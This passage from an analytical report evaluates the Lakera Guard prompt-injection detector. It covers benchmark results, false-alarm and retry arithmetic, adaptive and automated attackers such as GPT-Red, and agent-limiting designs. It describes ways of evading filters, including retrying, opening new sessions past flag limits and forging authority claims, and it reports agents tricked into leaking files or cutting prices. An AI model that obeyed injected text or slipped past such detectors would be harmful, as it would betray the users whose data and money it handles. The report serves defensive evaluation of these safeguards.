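Running several detectors also creates more ways to raise a false alarm. Lakera's *Screen content for threats* explains that, when enforcement is on, the main verdict is "flagged" if any detector finds a threat. A harmless message containing a phone number or an unfamiliar link could therefore count as an error in a test of harmful content. The paper describes the setting only as the "default policy" and doesn't list the detectors that counted. CeSIA's *BELLS-O (BELLS Operational)*, the guide to the benchmark's software, explains that a program called a result mapper turns each system's answer into a verdict, but it doesn't specify what Lakera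 Guard's mapper checks for. If that mapper uses the main verdict, some of the 61 false alarms may have nothing to do with harmful content.

BELLS-O therefore shows how Lakera Guard performs at its default settings, which some customers will keep. It doesn't show how the product performs after the tuning that Check Point recommends, or how many attacks it would still catch at a more lenient setting. Lakera Guard can report each detector's confidence level, so repeating the test once with those levels recorded would give the detection and false-alarm rates at every setting. It would also show which detectors caused the false alarms.

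### How fair the comparisons are

The two injection datasets became public in 2023 and 2024, so either Lakera Guard or PIGuard may have been trained on them. Lakera's warning about public benchmarks applies equally to PIGuard's very low false-positive rate and Lakera Guard's high detection rate.

The general models had a different handicap, because the researchers asked them whether each text was harmful, not whether it was an injection. None of them caught more than 69.2% of the injections overall. If an injection tries to make a chatbot do something silly, a model could reasonably answer that it isn't harmful. One of the two datasets has many attacks of this kind, and no general model caught more than half of them. On the other dataset, GPT-5.2 caught 96.0%, close to Lakera Guard's 99.5%. Waibl and colleagues say that a prompt written to detect injections might narrow the gap. The test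 is therefore weak evidence that general models are bad at spotting injections.

The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy in content moderation. A longer prompt raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model from Anthropic, by ten percentage points, but made GPT-5.2 less accurate. The researchers gave every general model the same short prompt, which treats them equally but doesn't show the best each can do.

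The jailbreak and injection tests in BELLS-O were also run only once. This is a minor problem for Lakera Guard, whose results hardly changed between runs in the content-moderation tests. A more serious gap is that BELLS-O doesn't include multi-message conversations or agents that use tools, both of which Lakera Guard is supposed to protect.

### When attacks are rare

About a fifth of the prompts in the injection test are attacks. In a real application the share is likely to be much smaller. If a is the share of messages that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are real attacks is:

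P = ad / (ad + (1 − a)f)

Suppose an application receives 100,000 messages and 100 of them are attacks. The first row of the table uses the advertised rates of 98% detection and 0.5% false positives. The other two rows use the rates from the BELLS-O injection test.

| Detector | Attacks flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard, as advertised | 98 | about 500 | 16% |
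| Lakera Guard, BELLS-O | about 96 | about 14,400 | 0.7% |
| PIGuard, BELLS-O | about 92 | about 300 | 24% |

At the rates measured in BELLS-O, a security team would have to read about 150 flagged messages to find one attack. Better detection would barely help, because a detector that caught all 100 attacks would still raise the same 14,400 false alarms. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the flags to be real. But if an application were under heavy attack, with one message in ten an attack, about 42% of the flags would be real even at the BELLS-O rates.

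These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because test prompts aren't ordinary traffic.

BELLS-O is also too small to confirm the lowest advertised false-alarm rates. Waibl and colleagues point out that a system with no false alarms on their 300 harmless requests could still have a true rate of up to 1.3%. To support Lakera's claim of 0.01% with 95% confidence, a detector would have to screen about 30,000 harmless messages without flagging one.

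## Whether a classifier can stop attackers who keep trying

BELLS-O counts how many attacks from a fixed list get past a detector. Critics of guardrail classifiers object that a real attacker can try again after each failure and needs to succeed only once. Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he is "deeply suspicious" of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, and calls 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security. His later post, *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, also treats 99% as failing, because a determined attacker will find the remaining 1%. On this view, a filter that is usually right is not a security boundary, because a boundary has to hold whatever the attacker sends.

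Few people in the business dispute that prompt injection may never be fully solved. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", Fortune (2025) reported. Sam Watts, a Lakera product manager, had said much the same that March in the FAR.AI talk *Lakera*. They disagree with Willison about how much an imperfect filter is worth.

### What retrying does to a detection rate

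Lakera Guard caught 95.6% of the injections in BELLS-O, so it missed 4.4%. If each attempt has the same independent chance m of getting past the detector, the chance that at least one of n attempts does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With m = 0.044 and n = 50, P is about 89%. If the application ends the session at the third flag, the rule tested on Gandalf players' sessions, the attacker succeeds only if one of the first three attempts gets through. P then falls to about 13%.

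| Detection rate | At least one passes in 50 attempts | At least one passes in 500 attempts | At least one passes before the third flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95.6% | 89% | almost 100% | 13% |
| 99% | 39% | 99% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 5% | 39% | 0.3% |

If a classifier's miss rate falls to a tenth of its previous value, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, which is a real obstacle for someone typing prompts by hand but not for someone running a script.

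Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the defender or the attacker. Lakera says its classifier gives the same answer to the same text, so resending a blocked message doesn't help, and fifty rewordings of one idea may all fail for the same reason. But an adaptive attacker learns from each failure. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) reports that an email assistant fell for fewer than 1% of a fixed set of attacks, while an automated attacker that revised its attempts succeeded 96.7% of the time. The target was the assistant, not Lakera Guard, but the gap shows that a test on a fixed list may reveal little about how a system holds up against an adaptive attacker.

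The three-flag limit also works only if the attacker can't come back. Seventeen new sessions of three attempts each would bring the attacker's chance of success back to about 90%. A shop can slow this down by making customers log in, but the operator of an anonymous chatbot has few ways to do so. The limit suits indirect injection even less because the session belongs to the victim, so three poisoned emails could lock out the person who received them.

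However, an attack that gets past the filter may still fail against the model. If one in ten of the attacks that reached the model succeeded, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would fall from 89% to 20%. This again assumes that the attempts are independent, and an attack subtle enough to evade the filter may be more likely than average to work on the model.

*Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks against six guardrail classifiers that succeeded up to 100% of the time in some cases. The abstract names products from Microsoft and Meta but not Lakera Guard, so the result can't be counted against Lakera.

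Attackers can also get past home-made guardrails quickly. Van hamme's *Lessons from the Blue41 x OWASP workshop on breaking AI guardrails* reports that security professionals built guardrails to protect secrets, then attacked one another's and extracted every secret within 40 minutes. Van hamme's company sells software that monitors agents' behaviour, but he still advises keeping guardrails because they make attacks harder.

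### The same email can be harmless or an attack

Suppose Priya has an assistant that can read her email and send files. A colleague emails her, "Could you forward the venue contract to Tom at the caterers?" If Priya has told the assistant to handle routine requests, it should forward the contract. If she has asked only for a summary of her inbox, it should mention the request but not send the contract.

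A classifier that reads only the email has to give the same answer in both cases, because the email is identical, and it will be wrong in one of them. Even if it also reads Priya's request, it can't tell whether Tom works for the caterers.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this kind of problem with 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. Only one email in each pair claimed some authority for the request, such as a company policy. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's guardrail classifier, had AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59 at distinguishing the two kinds of email. AUROC is the chance that a classifier rates a random email with the claim as more suspicious than a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

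The test is rather hard on Prompt Guard, because neither version of the emails contains the phrases that such classifiers learn to spot, and claims of authority in an office are often true. This also makes the problem difficult. An attacker can always claim whatever would make a request legitimate, and a defender who rejects all such claims will reject the true ones too. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude, in what they call an informal argument, that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests.

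OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that input filters usually miss well-developed attacks. It compares spotting such an attack to spotting a lie, "often without necessary context". One example from 2025, written as a routine follow-up about staff restructuring, worked in half of the tests on ChatGPT.

### From a password game to agents

Players of the original Gandalf game type into a chat box to obtain one word. Someone attacking an agent may hide text in a document to trigger a payment or an email. A detector trained on the first kind of attack may miss the second.

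Some evidence for this worry comes from Mozilla.ai's page on Meta's newer classifier, *Prompt Guard 2*. The classifier caught 97.3% of a set of Gandalf prompts but had an F1 score of only 0.235 on another injection set, from the company deepset. F1 combines the detection rate, also called recall, with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

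A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1, and one with very low precision or recall scores close to 0. F1 and the detection rate are different measures, so the 0.97 and 0.24 aren't directly comparable. Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* warns against comparing scores across datasets or metrics.

The second result, an F1 of 0.235 on the deepset data, is still poor. If Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms there, it caught only 13% of the attacks. If it caught 97%, as it did on the Gandalf data, about 87% of its flags were wrong. That is unlikely for a classifier that flagged only 3.2% of the harmless texts in a third set, so it probably missed most of the attacks. However, the samples may be small, because the exact Gandalf score equals 109 out of 112. Meta also designed this version for explicit attacks, and the two sets may define injection differently. Lakera Guard learns from sources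 besides the game and may do better.

Lakera's researchers found in *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) that attacks written for one mock application became much less effective in another. This doesn't prove that detectors transfer badly, because a detector may still recognize an attack that fails in a new setting. Lakera now also collects attacks on mock agents through Gandalf: Agent Breaker, and these should be closer to the attacks its customers face.

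### Lakera's replies

Lakera's *AI follows instructions—but what happens when those instructions are hijacked?* recommends several layers of defence rather than a classifier alone, and states that "no single solution exists". Lakera also relies on frequent updates based on new attacks, which it says it analyses every day through Gandalf. These updates should work well against tricks that spread online. They help less against an attack written for one company and used once, because Lakera can't learn from an attack that nobody notices.

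Lakera's *Stop letting models grade their own homework* argues for using a classifier instead of the popular alternative, a prompted general model. A prompted model follows instructions, so an attacker can try to make it answer "safe" by including instructions in the message. Lakera's prompt-attack classifier doesn't follow instructions, so this method doesn't work on it. It can still be wrong, however, and because it is consistent, an attacker who finds a message that passes can reuse it until Lakera changes the detector. The post gives no measurements to support its claim that prompted models fail "systemically".

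Lakera handles context better for agents. Its *Dangerous Deviation* detector, described in *Agent Behavior Defense*, examines what the agent is about to do and flags a tool call only if it is dangerous and nothing in the user's or developer's messages justifies it. Instructions in an email or web page never count as justification. If Priya had asked only for a summary, the detector could flag an attempt to send the contract to an outside address. If she had asked the assistant to deal with her colleague's requests, the detector would have to determine whether that covered sending a contract to Tom.

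This detector is still in beta, and Lakera has set it to avoid false alarms even if it misses more cases. It flags actions that leak data, widen access, or delete or wipe resources. An agent tricked into selling stock at a tenth of its price doesn't obviously fit any of these categories. The first version, which Check Point announced in June 2026 as the "Off-Task Action" detector, flagged any tool call inconsistent with the user's intent. The narrower rule should annoy customers less, but it lets more unwanted actions through.

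The check also depends on what the customer's software sends. According to Lakera's *Screening Agent Conversations*, the request must include the conversation history, and leaving out the descriptions of the agent's tools may make the detector less accurate.

### What the b3 benchmark measures

Lakera also cites b3, the "backbone breaker benchmark", which its researchers built with the UK government's AI Security Institute. A backbone is the language model that drives an agent. The benchmark measures how well these models resist attacks without added protection, so its results don't show how well Lakera Guard works.

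Bazinska and colleagues built b3 from ten "threat snapshots", each capturing a mock agent at one moment. A snapshot specifies all the text the model has received so far, where the attacker's text goes, and how to score the model's response. Each has three versions: one with a basic system prompt, one with a stricter prompt and sometimes additional harmless material, and one that keeps the basic prompt and adds the same model as a judge.

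The attacks came from 947 people who played a trial version of Agent Breaker against seven models. They produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935, or about 6%, succeeded. The researchers replayed the successful attacks against all seven models and kept the best 210. To test a model, b3 runs 21 attacks five times each on each version of each snapshot, for a total of 3,150 scored responses. The model's vulnerability is its average score, from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

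Among 34 models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. Letting models reason before answering made most of them safer, but not the very smallest. Without reasoning, larger models were no safer than smaller ones from the same family. More capable models tended to be safer, but the two most capable ranked only 8th and 14th. Closed models generally did better than open ones, though their providers may have added extra filters.

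The attacks in b3 may make newer models look more secure than they are, because the researchers chose the ones that worked best against seven older models. They found that the models' ranking barely changed when they selected attacks differently, but players had written all the candidate attacks against those same seven models. The benchmark also doesn't measure how useful a model is or what happens over several steps.

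Scores depended heavily on the strength of the attacks. Across the seven older models, the 210 chosen attacks averaged 0.56, compared with 0.18 for the weaker ones that Lakera released to the public. A detector's miss rate could depend as heavily on who wrote the attacks, which is another reason to treat the 4.4% with caution. Developers can run b3 with an outside defence added, so Lakera could use it to show how much Lakera Guard reduces each model's vulnerability. Bazinska and colleagues left such tests to future work.

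### Limiting what an agent can do

Willison's alternative is to assume that some attacks will succeed and to remove their means of doing harm. His "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to text an attacker may have written, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak data, and removing any one prevents that kind of theft. Willison thinks the ability to send is usually the easiest to remove. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", as AgentWiki describes it, similarly allows an autonomous agent no more than two of the three in one session.

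This approach can give a guarantee that detection can't. If Priya's assistant has no way to send anything outside the company, no email can make it send the contract to Tom, however many versions an attacker tries. But the developer has to find every way data could leave, and Willison warns that even loading an image or showing a link can send it to an attacker. The restriction also doesn't stop a poisoned email from making the assistant give Priya a false summary.

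Limits can also make an assistant less useful, for example by stopping it from forwarding files. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an agent forbidden to act on outside text would ignore a genuine approval from a head of department. OpenAI suggests a less drastic approach, which is to treat an agent like a customer-service worker whose software caps refunds. With a cap of $50 per order, an attacker could still get a fraudulent refund of $40, but couldn't take more than $50 from any order. Before some transfers of data, ChatGPT shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, which helps if the user reads it.

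Detection is most useful against the harm that remains possible within those limits. It can stop many attacks that exploit actions the agent must be free to take, and it can alert a security team to attempted attacks, but it can't be relied on to stop any particular one. Lakera Guard also offers a simple limit, a list of permitted tools, which works the same way regardless of the text's content. However, the list only permits or blocks whole tools, so an assistant allowed to send email can still send it to the wrong person.

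### Automated attackers

Bazinska and colleagues recruited players because, they wrote in October 2025, automated methods weren't yet good enough to produce the attacks they needed. By contrast, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes using automated attackers to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent.

OpenAI's most advanced attacker, GPT-Red, followed in July 2026. OpenAI trained it against a group of defending models, rewarding GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their tasks. *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that in a recreated public contest against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human attackers in 13%. Some of that lead came from GPT-Red being able to test its attacks on the target before submitting them. An ordinary GPT-5.5 limited to one untested attack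 did about as well as the humans, and it did better when it could test first.

GPT-Red also beat a working agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut a price to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. A limit of three flags offers little protection against an attacker that has already made its failed attempts elsewhere. Defenders also cannot rely on attackers giving up out of boredom, as many Gandalf players did.

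Training against the same attacker, GPT-Red, has made models harder to fool. After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, the model failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. But for types of attack and task held out from training, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports defender success rates from just over 50% to 89%, and it describes robustness as "far from solved".

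OpenAI is replacing people with automated attackers for producing training data in bulk. Wallace and colleagues argue that collections of human attacks are too small, so models learn the patterns in them and remain vulnerable to new ones. They also say that people may still think of scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't, and OpenAI continues to use human testers. Others also still pay people to devise attacks. In November, Cawley (2026) reported in *This security company is offering $10,000...* on a prize for breaking one firm's tool for protecting agents.

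Lakera still presents Gandalf as its main source of new attacks. It can't switch to GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps in-house, but GPT-5.5's results suggest that a general model with a target to practise on would work well enough instead. Attackers can build one too, so a detector trained mainly on what people type into a game will increasingly have to detect attacks written by models.
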